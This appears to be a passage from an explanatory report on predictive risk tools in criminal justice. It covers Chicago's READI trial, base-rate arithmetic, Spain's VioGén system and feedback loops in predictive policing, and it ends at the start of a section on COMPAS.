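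*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) tested the programme on 2,456 men from five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. Some were found using an algorithm similar to the one above, which ranked people by their risk of being a victim of, or arrested for, a violent gun crime. Local outreach workers suggested others they believed to be in the greatest danger, and a smaller group came from jails, prisons and parole. About half of the men, chosen at random, were offered a place in the programme, and the others remained free to seek help elsewhere.

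The men were at very high risk. Over the next 20 months, the control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 men, 52 times the city rate. Part of that gap reflects the men's sex, age and neighbourhood. The control group's rate was 2.7 times that of other men aged 18 to 34 in the same neighbourhoods.

Some 55 percent of the men with an offer started the programme, about the same as in programmes for teenagers still in school. But READI did not produce a clear reduction in serious violence. The primary outcome was an index that averaged three measures, and the change in it was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The separate measures, estimated for men who actually started, moved in different directions:

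- Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65 percent.
- Shooting and homicide victimizations fell by 12 percent.
- Arrests for other serious violent crimes rose by 11 percent.

The 65 percent figure is the one people are most likely to quote, but it's much less certain than it sounds. It represents 2.2 fewer arrests per 100 participants, or about 15 arrests in all. The result is borderline significant by itself (p = 0.05) and not significant after adjusting for the testing of three measures (p = 0.13). Bhatt and colleagues had originally planned to combine all the arrests into one measure. They had a sensible reason to separate the shootings, having seen how high the men's risk was, but this means the most impressive result comes from a category they hadn't planned. Arrests are also a poor measure of shootings in a city where police solve so few of them. The changes in the other two measures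 could easily be due to chance.

The economic case looks stronger. Bhatt and colleagues estimate that READI saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, against a cost of about $52,000, a statistically significant result (p = 0.03 for the lower figure). But shootings and homicides are so costly that they dominate the calculation, so the estimate depends heavily on the same small number of incidents. A city might still reasonably fund such a programme as promising but unproven, given what is at stake and how few alternatives have good evidence behind them.

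### Algorithms and outreach workers

The results differed by how the researchers had found the men. Among those outreach workers referred, the index of serious violence fell significantly. Arrests for shootings and homicides were 79 percent lower and victimizations 43 percent lower, with adjusted p-values of 0.03 and 0.08. Among the men the algorithm selected, no result was close to significant. Only 37 percent of these men started READI, often because outreach workers couldn't find them, compared with 78 percent of the outreach referrals. With so few participants, the estimates for this group are very imprecise, so READI may still have helped them.

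In the control group, men selected by the algorithm and men referred by outreach workers were involved in gun violence at similar rates. This was despite a gap in average predicted risk, which was 14 percent for the algorithm's selections and 9 percent for the outreach referrals. The outreach workers evidently knew things that police records lacked, such as who was in the middle of a feud.

But the gains among men referred by outreach workers were concentrated among those the algorithm also rated as high risk. Three-quarters of the men they referred had a below-average or missing risk score, and READI had no visible effect on those men. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that people and algorithms may work better together, but they call this analysis exploratory and couldn't explain the pattern. A new trial would be needed to find out whether choosing men by both methods prevents more shootings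 than choosing them by one.

The trial illustrates why a good forecast can fail to prevent violence. A risk score estimates what will happen to someone if nothing changes. A programme's benefit depends on how much it changes that outcome, and the people at highest risk may be hard to find, unwilling to join or unaffected by the help. For example, the 500 people ranked at highest risk in Heller and colleagues' test included 83 future shooting victims. If all 500 joined a programme that halved their risk, it would prevent about 41 shootings, or 1 percent of the city's total. If only 37 percent joined, as with the algorithm's referrals to READI, and their risk was average for the group, it would prevent about 15.

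Better forecasts make it easier to find out what works, because a trial that recruits people at higher risk needs fewer of them. Heller and colleagues calculate that a trial of a programme that halves the risk would need 680 people from the top 1 percent of their ranking, but 1,092 from the next 1 percent.

### Offering help or directing enforcement

A score can justify offering someone a job without justifying surveillance, because a mistaken offer does much less harm. If an outreach worker offers a place to a man who was never in danger, he can decline, and the main loss is that somebody else could have used it. If police respond to the score by stopping him more often or seeking a longer sentence, the error harms him. For this reason, Heller and colleagues oppose using their predictions for enforcement. They also point out that they predicted victims and have no evidence on how well the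 model would identify offenders. READI's organizers gave the police no information about the men the algorithm selected.

Chicago's police used one score both to offer people help and to target them for enforcement. This made the offer of help less credible, because the visitor came from the department that might later use the visit to justify harsher charges. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people on their list without offering help.

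Police can also take part in prevention. In focused deterrence, police and community members approach a small number of people at high risk, warn them about the consequences of further violence and offer them services. According to the R Street Institute, a review of two dozen evaluations found that most of these programmes reduced violence, often by a lot. But as Saunders and colleagues note, police and community groups had picked these people by hand rather than with a statistical model. Most of the studies also measured crime in the surrounding community instead of following the people who were warned. The findings therefore support a type of response, but they don't show that an algorithm should choose who receives it.

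None of the Chicago studies tested whether help works better than enforcement. The police list and READI involved different people, models and years, and READI was far more intensive than an occasional visit from an officer. A fair test would randomly assign people with similar scores to either services or police attention, which would raise obvious ethical problems. The main argument for using scores to offer help is that a mistaken prediction does less harm than it would in policing. Some results are also encouraging, but they are uncertain.

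Several less fraught comparisons are also missing. READI combined a job, therapy and outreach, so the trial can't show which of them mattered or whether a cheaper version would work as well. The Chicago evaluation didn't compare the Strategic Subject List with a list drawn up by district commanders, so we can't tell whether the first score gave the police any information they didn't already have.

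## Why are most warnings of rare harms false?

Shootings in Chicago are common enough that a good model could pick out a small group of people in real danger. The attacks governments most want to prevent are far rarer. When almost nobody in a population will carry out an attack, even an excellent detector mostly flags people who never would.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a system screens N people. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The population contains N × b future attackers, and the system flags N × b × s of them. It also flags N × (1 − b) × f of the harmless people. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

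precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Here the evidence is the flag, b is the probability before the flag, and precision is the probability after it.

In an invented example, a system screens 10 million people, of whom 100 will carry out an attack. It flags 90 percent of those 100 and only 0.1 percent of everyone else.

| | Future attackers | Harmless people |
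|---|---|---|
| Screened | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,989,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,090 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9 percent, even though the system correctly clears 99.9 percent of harmless people. A salesman could truthfully quote the 99.9 percent figure to a police chief, who would probably then expect most flags to be right.

Most of the detector's flags are wrong because attackers are so rare. If the same detector screened a group in which one person in 100 was a future attacker, its precision would be 90 percent. In the original population, even catching all 100 attackers would raise precision to only 1 percent. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009 percent, or nine per million harmless people. Confirming a rate that low would take data on millions of harmless people.

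The theorem is easier to use with odds. Before screening, the odds that a given person is an attacker are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies the odds by s/f, which is 900, and brings them to about 1 to 111. The flag is very strong evidence, but the starting odds were so low that the person is still almost certainly harmless.

### The violence flag

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American pretrial tool, puts a "violence flag" on people it rates as more likely to be arrested for a violent offence if a judge releases them. D. James Greiner and colleagues checked the flag on more than 60,000 cases in Harris County, Texas, from 2017 to 2019. *PSA Research*, a page of summaries by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), reports that police made a new violent arrest in 10.2 percent of the flagged cases and 3.6 percent of the others. The flag's precision was about 10 percent, meaning that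 about nine in ten flags were false. APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* reports a precision of between 4 and 11 percent in the data used to develop the tool.

The flag does carry information, because flagged people were nearly three times as likely as unflagged people to have a new violent arrest. In the invented example, flagged people are almost 9,000 times as likely to attack as unflagged people, but precision is still less than a tenth of the PSA's. This is because the attacks are much rarer than violent rearrests, which happened to 7 percent of released people in Fulton County, Georgia, and 8 percent in Pierce County, Washington. If two tools predict different events, readers can therefore learn little about which is better by comparing their precision.

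The Harris County figure has the usual weaknesses of arrest data, and it also leaves out anyone a judge kept in jail. If judges detained the most dangerous of the flagged people, precision among everyone flagged could be higher than 10 percent.

### Adding a second review

One way to reduce false alarms is to have people check the flags. Suppose reviewers in the invented example keep 90 percent of the true flags and only 5 percent of the false ones. That leaves 81 attackers and about 500 harmless people, so the share of flags that are correct rises from 0.9 percent to about 14 percent. But the reviewers also discard nine real attackers, and if they see only flagged cases, they can't recover the ten the machine never flagged, so the system now misses 19.

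A further review of the same quality would raise precision to about three-quarters and the number of missed attackers to 27. This calculation assumes that the reviews are independent, meaning that a reviewer is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless person whom the machine flagged than any other harmless person. Under that assumption, enough rounds of checking would solve the problem.

Reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent of the machine's when both rely on the same evidence. The 10,000 harmless people it flagged are the ones who look most like attackers on that evidence. One of them may have written a violent short story, and a reviewer who doesn't know it's fiction may also mistake it for a threat. Reviewers who wrongly suspect 5 percent of ordinary people might wrongly suspect half of this group. Only 81 of the about 5,080 people still flagged after the review would then be real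 attackers, a precision of 1.6 percent instead of the 14 percent expected if the mistakes were independent. An employee of a chatbot company who rereads a flagged conversation faces the same problem.

The remedy is evidence the machine didn't have, such as the fact that the person is a novelist. Interviews and home visits can give a reviewer this evidence, but they take much longer than rereading a file and intrude on the person under review.

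### VioGén

Since July 2007, a system called VioGén has helped Spanish police estimate whether a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. It covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. An officer interviews the woman, checks other available information and answers 35 questions on topics such as weapons, recent threats and whether she has said she wants to leave. The program turns the answers into a risk level, which determines her protection, from follow-up calls at the lowest level to round-the-clock police at the highest.

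Officers can overrule the risk level but accept it about 95 percent of the time, according to a 2014 study cited in BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. This could mean that they defer to the software or that it is usually right. Still, their review is a weak check, because the officer who judges the score usually also supplied the answers behind it. If the woman left something out, the officer and the program are both likely to underestimate the danger.

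The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. According to a police report, she was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. The VioGén algorithm rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Neighbours had heard her screams, but they told the Times that nobody interviewed them. Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death.

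Judges are supposed to provide another check, but sometimes they rely on the score too. In 2016 VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state. But Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that the score is only one of the things she considers and that she sometimes grants orders to women with low ratings.

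Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggests that people should state their own decision before they see the machine's. This would stop the score from swaying the officer. It wouldn't help if the interview had gone badly, because both judgements would still depend on it.

#### What the deaths show

The Times found VioGén's ratings for 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of them as negligible or low risk. About 83 percent of active cases had those ratings in 2024, so if the ratings carried no information, about 81 of the 98 women would have had them too. The lower number suggests that the ratings separate women at higher and lower risk to some extent. The comparison is rough, because the deaths come from reports published between 2010 and 2022, and the women with higher ratings had more protection.

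More than half of the deaths were among women at the lowest risk levels because so many women were at those levels. A small risk for each of 80,000 women can add up to more deaths than a larger risk for each of 15,000. The interior ministry, which runs VioGén, also objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others.

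"Low risk" is a misleading name. According to the ministry, 14 percent of women rated low risk reported further harm, as did 8 percent of those rated negligible. Few people would call a one-in-seven chance of another assault low, and a woman who is told her risk is low may take fewer precautions.

VioGén also never assessed most of the women killed by partners or former partners. Of the 990 killed between 2007 and the Times investigation, only 247 had a VioGén score, and the police had received no report about the others. Even a perfect questionnaire would therefore have flagged only about a quarter of these deaths in advance. Specialists estimate that women report only two cases in ten (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*).

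#### Predicting a killing

Homicide is so rare that most warnings of it would be false even if the questionnaire were much better. VioGén has a separate scale for spotting cases that might end in a killing. In a test on 2,159 past cases, 159 of them homicides, the scale flagged 84 percent of the homicides and 40 percent of the other cases, so about one flag in seven was correct. But homicides made up 7 percent of that sample, whereas only about 0.03 percent of the women VioGén has assessed were later killed. At that base rate, about one flag in 1,600 would be correct.

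The Spanish government overhauled the system in January 2025 with the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025). The new version, VioGén-2, has no "negligible" level, so the lowest is now "low". It labels a case "special relevance" when its combination of warning signs makes very serious or lethal violence significantly more likely. For these cases, the program recommends that judges and prosecutors obtain an expert forensic assessment, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos estadísticos* (2026).

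*VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) reports that VioGén had 106,992 active cases at the end of October 2026. Of these, 89,541 were at low risk, 16,405 at medium, 1,026 at high and 20 at extreme. Another count put 14,037 cases in the special relevance category. By 23 November, partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain that year, 13 of whom had a previous complaint on record. Even if all 13 had carried the special relevance label, there would have been about one death for every thousand labelled cases.

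The label also covers severe violence that doesn't kill, so the share of its warnings that are correct must be higher than the share followed by a killing. Some apparent false alarms may also have been correct warnings about women whom police protection saved, since a prevented attack looks the same in the data as one that was never coming.

It isn't possible to tell from the public evidence how many attacks VioGén prevents. The government points out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 to about 15 percent of cases since 2007, but there was no comparison group, and Spain made many other changes to how it handles domestic violence in those years. The ministry declined to give the Times the risk scores of the 247 women who were killed, and the BBC found that nobody had carried out an independent audit with access to the data.

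### When a false alarm is worth it

Defenders of such systems have a good reply to all this: low precision can be acceptable if the response is cheap and the harm is severe. Suppose that acting on one person costs c, including whatever that person suffers. Acting stops a share e of the events that would otherwise happen, and each event does harm H. If the person has a probability p of causing the event, acting prevents an expected harm of p × e × H. That is more than the cost when

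p > c / (eH)

In the example of 10 million people, each attack might do $10 million of harm. A welfare call, in which someone phones or visits to ask how a person is doing, might cost $100 and stop one attack in ten. The call is then justified if the person's probability of attacking is at least 100 / (0.1 × 10,000,000), or 0.01 percent. The people the machine flags are far above that threshold, at 0.9 percent, even before any review. Calling all 10,090 of them would cost about $1 million and could be expected to stop nine attacks, so it would be odd to reject the calls because 99 percent of them went to harmless people.

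By contrast, if detention costs $200,000 per person and stops 95 percent of attacks, the rule requires a probability of about 2.1 percent. The machine's flags alone fall short of that, but after an independent review the probability rises to 14 percent, well above the threshold. The rule then recommends locking up 581 people, of whom about 500 would never have hurt anyone. If the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the machine, the probability is only 1.6 percent and the rule recommends against detention. The case for detaining hundreds of people could therefore depend on an untested assumption that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the machine's.

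Many people would refuse to detain the 581 even if the numbers were right. The rule adds up costs and benefits without regard to who bears them, so 500 people who did nothing lose their freedom for the safety of others. A defender of the rule can answer that c should include the value of liberty and that $200,000 was too low. This helps, but the formula can't determine how much an innocent person's freedom is worth. People who believe in a right not to be confined for something one hasn't done will say that no value of c is high enough. But states do confine harmless people in quarantine, so the right can't be absolute. Quarantine is usually short, however, and a test can often show whether someone is infected, whereas no test can show that a person would not have attacked.

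The rule is also hard to apply in practice. It concerns each person's own probability, whereas precision is an average over everyone flagged, so an action that seems justified for the group may not be justified for people just above the threshold. The rule also depends heavily on e and H, which are often guesses. A police visit might frighten or anger someone and make violence more likely, in which case e is negative and no probability is high enough to justify the visit. If someone claims that H is enormous, the required probability drops to almost nothing, and nearly any flag would justify acting.

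The PSA flag's precision of 10 percent might justify a phone call or regular check-ins, but detaining everyone it flags would mean jailing about ten people for each violent arrest prevented. APPR recommends that courts never include detention in the chart they use to turn PSA scores into release conditions, though the flag may still influence judges in practice.

The case for acting on weak predictions is stronger for VioGén. The woman is usually the one who asked for help, the man is already accused of abuse, and much of the harm from a false alarm is lost police time. But police time is limited, and the rule doesn't account for that because it is applied to one person at a time. One police union says that some officers are responsible for more than 100 women. In January 2025, VioGén rated Lina, a woman in Benalmádena, at medium risk, which meant that an officer had to follow up within 30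 days. She died in a fire three weeks later, and police arrested her former partner. A high rating would have required a follow-up within a week. Nobody knows whether that would have saved her, and doing the same for every woman now at medium risk would require more than 16,000 follow-ups within a week.

The expert assessments that VioGén-2 recommends are a sensible response to a warning that is usually false, because they add new evidence and cost far less than round-the-clock protection. But Bolaños (October 2026) reported in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that the units that assess victims were overloaded in some places and did not yet exist in others.

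## How does acting on predictions distort the data?

Counting a system's false alarms requires knowing what happened after each prediction. This becomes harder once police act on the predictions, because their actions affect both how much crime occurs and how much of it is recorded. The next forecast then relies on those records, which creates a feedback loop.

Critics worry most about a runaway feedback loop, in which police patrol a district, find crime there because they are looking for it, and treat the extra records as a reason to patrol it even more. Whether this happens depends largely on how police learn about crimes.

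### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied the problem with a model of one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every day has three steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols the district of that colour.
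3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Patrols are assigned according to recorded crime, but the officer records crime only in the districts visited. The goal is to divide patrols in proportion to true crime. The model assumes that the officer finds crime at the district's true rate, which is a favorable assumption for the police.

Suppose the true rates are equal, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because police used to patrol A more. The officer goes to A on about 60 percent of days and so finds about 60 percent of new crimes there. New balls are therefore added in about the same ratio as the old ones. Nothing pulls the split back to 50–50, so the officer may never learn that the rates are equal. Chance moves the split around at first, but each new ball matters less than the last, and eventually the split settles. Ensign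 and colleagues show that the final share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers. The share will probably end up between 50 and 70 percent if the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, but every split is equally likely if it starts with one of each.

It is realistic to assume that police patrols start out uneven. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tracked nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. Officers spent 0.36 percent more time in a neighbourhood for each percentage point increase in its share of Black residents, and a disparity remained after the researchers controlled for crime-driven demand for policing.

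Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or about 52 percent. But if B's current share of the balls is b, its expected share of new balls is

0.11b / (0.11b + 0.10(1 − b))

This is larger than b whenever both colours are in the urn, so B's share tends to rise. Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100 percent in the long run.

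The loop can be very slow, however. If each district starts with 50 balls, and we ignore chance, B's share reaches two-thirds only after about 150,000 recorded crimes. One officer who finds a crime every nine or ten days would need almost 4,000 years to record that many. The loop works faster when the districts' crime rates are higher or differ more, or when the system discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with an estimated 3.7 and 2.8 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. A proportional split would have sent 57 percent of patrols to the busier neighbourhood, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting all of them.

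### Correcting for patrols

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover, with a larger share discarded where patrols are more frequent. If the officer goes to A 90 percent of the time, the department discards 90 percent of the discoveries there and 10 percent of those in B. With equal crime rates, A and B then add records at the same rate, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. With unequal rates, the records settle at the true ratio between them. The correction needs no access to the forecasting software because it changes only the input data. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, it brought the average split close to the correct one, although individual runs still varied a lot.

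Residents' crime reports also weaken the loop, because people can call the police from a district that no officer is patrolling. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports don't remove the error completely, though the remaining error may be small. If residents report crime at its true rate, and their reports count as much as crimes discovered by police, then under the paper's formula about 60 percent of patrols go to the busier Oakland neighbourhood, when the correct share is 57 percent.

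*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures showing that victims and witnesses report about 80 percent of reported crimes, while police at the scene report only about 6 percent. The feedback loop in which police find more crime where predictions send them should therefore be weak for many crimes, such as burglary, but much stronger for drug possession, which seldom has a victim who calls the police.

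### Drug crime in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had drawn attention to the problem a year earlier in *To predict and serve?* (2016), which simulated drug policing in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey measured drug use without relying on police data. They combined the survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's residents, and estimated that drug use was fairly even across Oakland. But drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

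Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. The algorithm was only reproducing a pattern already in the records, so this result doesn't involve a feedback loop. To test for one, they added 20 percent more crimes wherever the algorithm sent patrols and used the new totals in later forecasts. Predicted crime became increasingly concentrated in the targeted areas. The 20 percent was an assumption, and the simulation didn't include any deterrent effect from patrols.

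PredPol objected that it doesn't use drug offences or arrests to make predictions, and The Markup (2021) noted that the study included none of the company's actual predictions. Lum's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland records included drug incidents that hadn't led to an arrest, and that any records that cover some neighbourhoods better than others will cause a similar problem. It added that the loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. This is a good defence of the general argument, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for burglary.

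### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) looked for bias in the Los Angeles trial, in which officers received PredPol's map on some days and an analyst's map on others. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. They and Valasik found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two sets of days, either across whole police divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes marked on the maps (p = 0.40). Total arrests in the divisions didn't differ significantly either.

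Inside the boxes, however, the algorithm's map led to many more arrests:

| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Black share, analyst's boxes | Black share, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 6% | 15% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 26% | 26% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 70% | 76% |

(The North Hollywood figures for the algorithm allow for its smaller number of days.)

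Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill. This comparison offers limited reassurance because it covers all types of crime, including some that are recorded only when an officer finds them. If extra patrols uncover more drug possession, arrests and recorded crimes both rise, and the ratio can stay the same.

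The trial could have detected a large, immediate change in who was arrested, but it could easily have missed a modest one because there were so few arrests in the boxes. The Black share of arrests did rise in two of the three divisions. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest. They also didn't test whether arrests were already biased under the analyst's map.

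The trial also could not show whether a feedback loop was building up. The two maps alternated at random within the same divisions, so patrols under either map contributed to the same crime records. Any distortion would have affected both maps, so comparing them would not have revealed it. The trial is useful evidence about arrests under a burglary and car-crime forecast, but it doesn't refute a simulation of drug policing over time.

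### When victims don't call

Crime data that leaves out arrests and police discoveries still isn't neutral, because victims report crime more often in some places than in others. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated this problem in Bogotá, Colombia. In a survey of about 10,000 residents, the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13 to 33 percent across districts. The researchers generated several years of artificial crimes to match the survey, hid the unreported ones, and trained a PredPol-style model on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 squares, each a kilometre across, with the highest predicted crime.

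In Usaquén, where only 13 percent of victims reported crimes, the model selected about 20 percent as many hot spots as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28 percent reported them, it selected 126 percent as many. A moving average of past crimes had similar errors, so a simpler method wouldn't have solved the problem.

Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the true number, but the model still often placed them in the wrong squares within a district. A full correction would need a reporting rate for every square, which no survey provides.

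The errors in Bogotá didn't consistently favour rich or poor districts. Usaquén is one of the wealthiest. Akpinar and colleagues also cite an American study in which Black victims of assaults by Black offenders had the highest reporting rate of any group, so it isn't safe to assume that poor or minority areas always report less. Police conduct can also change reporting. In Milwaukee, residents of Black neighbourhoods became much less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. A forecast based on those calls would have shown less crime because residents had lost trust in the police.

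### Baltimore

The Bogotá simulation had no loop, because the patrols didn't affect the data. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, added one to a simulation based on Baltimore's crime records. They ran PredPol's algorithm for 300 days alongside two ordinary density maps, one using a month of past crime and the other at least a year. The eight settings combined three choices:

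- 40 or 400 officers
- all crimes or aggravated assaults only
- records of police discoveries alone, or of discoveries plus a random 40 percent of crimes as resident reports

On average, PredPol's patrols detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. In five settings, PredPol also had the smallest gap between the average shares of police sent to Black and White neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, compared with only three for the long-term map. By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate in six settings. A short trial could therefore favour a system that would do worse over several years.

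The direction of the drift depended on which crimes were included. PredPol's patrols moved towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when the data covered all crimes, but towards Black neighbourhoods when it covered only aggravated assaults. Sometimes the racial gap shrank because patrols were moving towards the group that had started with fewer of them, and a longer simulation might have shown the gap reopening in the other direction.

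For these results, Semsar and colleagues assumed that police records list every crime, that all neighbourhoods report crime at the same rate and that police presence doesn't deter crime. They also gave a single officer a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime in the neighbourhood, which is probably far too high and makes the loop stronger. Real crime also moved around the city during the 300 days, so the loop can't account for all of the drift.

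### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sending a patrol tends to add records, but detaining someone leaves one missing, because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which the decision itself determines whose outcomes can be observed. Ensign and colleagues suspect that tools for predicting reoffending have feedback problems for this reason.

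Suppose a pretrial risk tool gives 200 people the same score, and 60 of them, or 30 percent, would be rearrested if a judge released everyone. The judge notices things that aren't in the file and detains the 100 people who seem most worrying, including 45 of the 60. Police later rearrest 15 of the 100 people released. A developer who trains a new tool on these outcomes will conclude that people with this score have a 15 percent risk of rearrest. If judges then trust the new tool and release all 200, 60 will be rearrested instead of the expected 30.

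Selective labels can also hide the errors of a tool that exaggerates risk. If judges detain everyone above a certain score, the court has no record of how people in that group behave when released, so its data will never show that most of them would have stayed out of trouble.

### Prevention that hides its own success

Even when everyone's outcome is visible, a successful intervention can make a good prediction look bad. Suppose a tool correctly gives 100 people a 20 percent risk of being shot. A jobs programme halves the risk, and ten of them are shot instead of twenty. Anyone who compares the forecast with the outcome will think the tool overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the city retrains the tool on the new data, these people's scores will fall to 10 percent. They may then drop below the programme's threshold and lose the help that reduced their risk.

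A useless programme could leave the same records. If the true risk was 10 percent all along, ten people would be shot with or without the programme, and its managers could still claim to have prevented ten shootings. The outcomes of the people who received help can't show whether the programme worked.

The same problem affects patrols. Akpinar and colleagues warn that a model could move officers away from neighbourhoods where they are deterring crime, because recorded crime has fallen there. This feedback loop counteracts the runaway kind, because patrols reduce the recorded crime that attracted them. If better policing also builds trust and encourages more victims to come forward, recorded crime could rise while actual crime falls.

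### Audits and held-out cases

The simplest remedies are to record where patrols went and whether a resident or an officer first reported each crime, and to forecast only crimes that usually come to light without a patrol. In the Pittsburgh trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues chose serious violent offences partly for this reason. Analysts can also look for areas whose reporting patterns differ from those of similar areas, as in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026). An unusual pattern is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much crime is missing from the records.

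Corrections also have to work when people use them. In *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) asked 182 Colombian police captains which of two fictional neighbourhoods had more crime. For example, 120 reports at a 75 percent reporting rate imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at a 50 percent rate imply 200. The captains chose correctly 77 percent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41 percent of the time when they had to adjust for reporting rates. In a version where their choices affected later reporting rates, 37 percent fell into a self-reinforcing pattern of overprediction, so people can create such a loop without any software. An algorithm that made the correction didn't improve the average result, because the captains who most needed its advice tended to overrule it.

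Random audits provide evidence that doesn't depend on the forecast. A department could send a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen boxes and compare what officers find there with what they find in the predicted ones. This takes officers away from places that probably need them more, and it exposes people in quiet areas to police attention for the sake of data. Audits are also slow to produce evidence about uncommon crimes. Going by the accuracy figures from Southwest Los Angeles, fewer than one random box in 400 would contain a burglary or car crime on a given shift.

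Another option is to make predictions but not act on a random selection of them. This shows what happens without the intervention, so it can distinguish a bad forecast from successful prevention. It can also allow serious harm. In Pittsburgh, researchers hid half of the hot spots from the police. If the patrols caused the whole difference between the two halves, hiding those hot spots allowed about 24 serious violent crimes that patrols would have prevented.

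The Pittsburgh police couldn't patrol everywhere, and rotating the hidden areas spread the risk. A lottery is similarly easy to defend when a jobs programme has more eligible people than places. It would be much harder to justify withholding protection from randomly chosen women whom the Spanish police consider at high risk from a violent partner. A court could learn how the people it detains would behave if released only by releasing some of them, and one might hurt somebody. For the most severe harms, a responsible agency is therefore least willing to hold out the cases it would learn the most from.

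### Loops in the field

Sometimes an administrative change creates held-out cases by accident. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added two types of burglary to the forecast, which moved many of the boxes marking where crime was predicted. The software kept calculating the old boxes, but officers no longer received them. Jabri compared these unused boxes with boxes officers had received before the change, adjusting for each location's usual and recent crime.

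Serious property and violent crime was about 30 percent lower when officers received the boxes. Reports of shots fired increased, and there was weaker evidence that traffic incidents did too. Both serious crimes and reports of shots fired went into the forecast, so patrols seem to have lowered some of its inputs and raised others. In and around the boxes, arrests for serious violence fell among white people but not among Black people. The police hadn't chosen the boxes at random or recorded where patrol cars went, so these findings are less certain than those of a good randomized trial. Still, they're direct evidence that acting on a forecast changes the data for the next one, and that the direction of the change depends on the type of crime.

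This is only part of a runaway loop. Theory shows that a full loop must eventually develop if a system learns only from what its patrols find, and simulations produce strong drift within a year or so under assumptions that favour it. Neither Jabri nor the Los Angeles researchers followed a department long enough to see whether its own records made its patrols more and more concentrated. On this evidence, a runaway loop is plausible for drug or traffic enforcement and less likely for burglary, but nobody has yet shown one from start to finish in a real police department.

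## Can a risk score treat groups with different arrest rates equally?

A risk score can treat these groups equally by some definitions of equality, but not by all of them at once. This conflict drew public attention in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

### The COMPAS dispute

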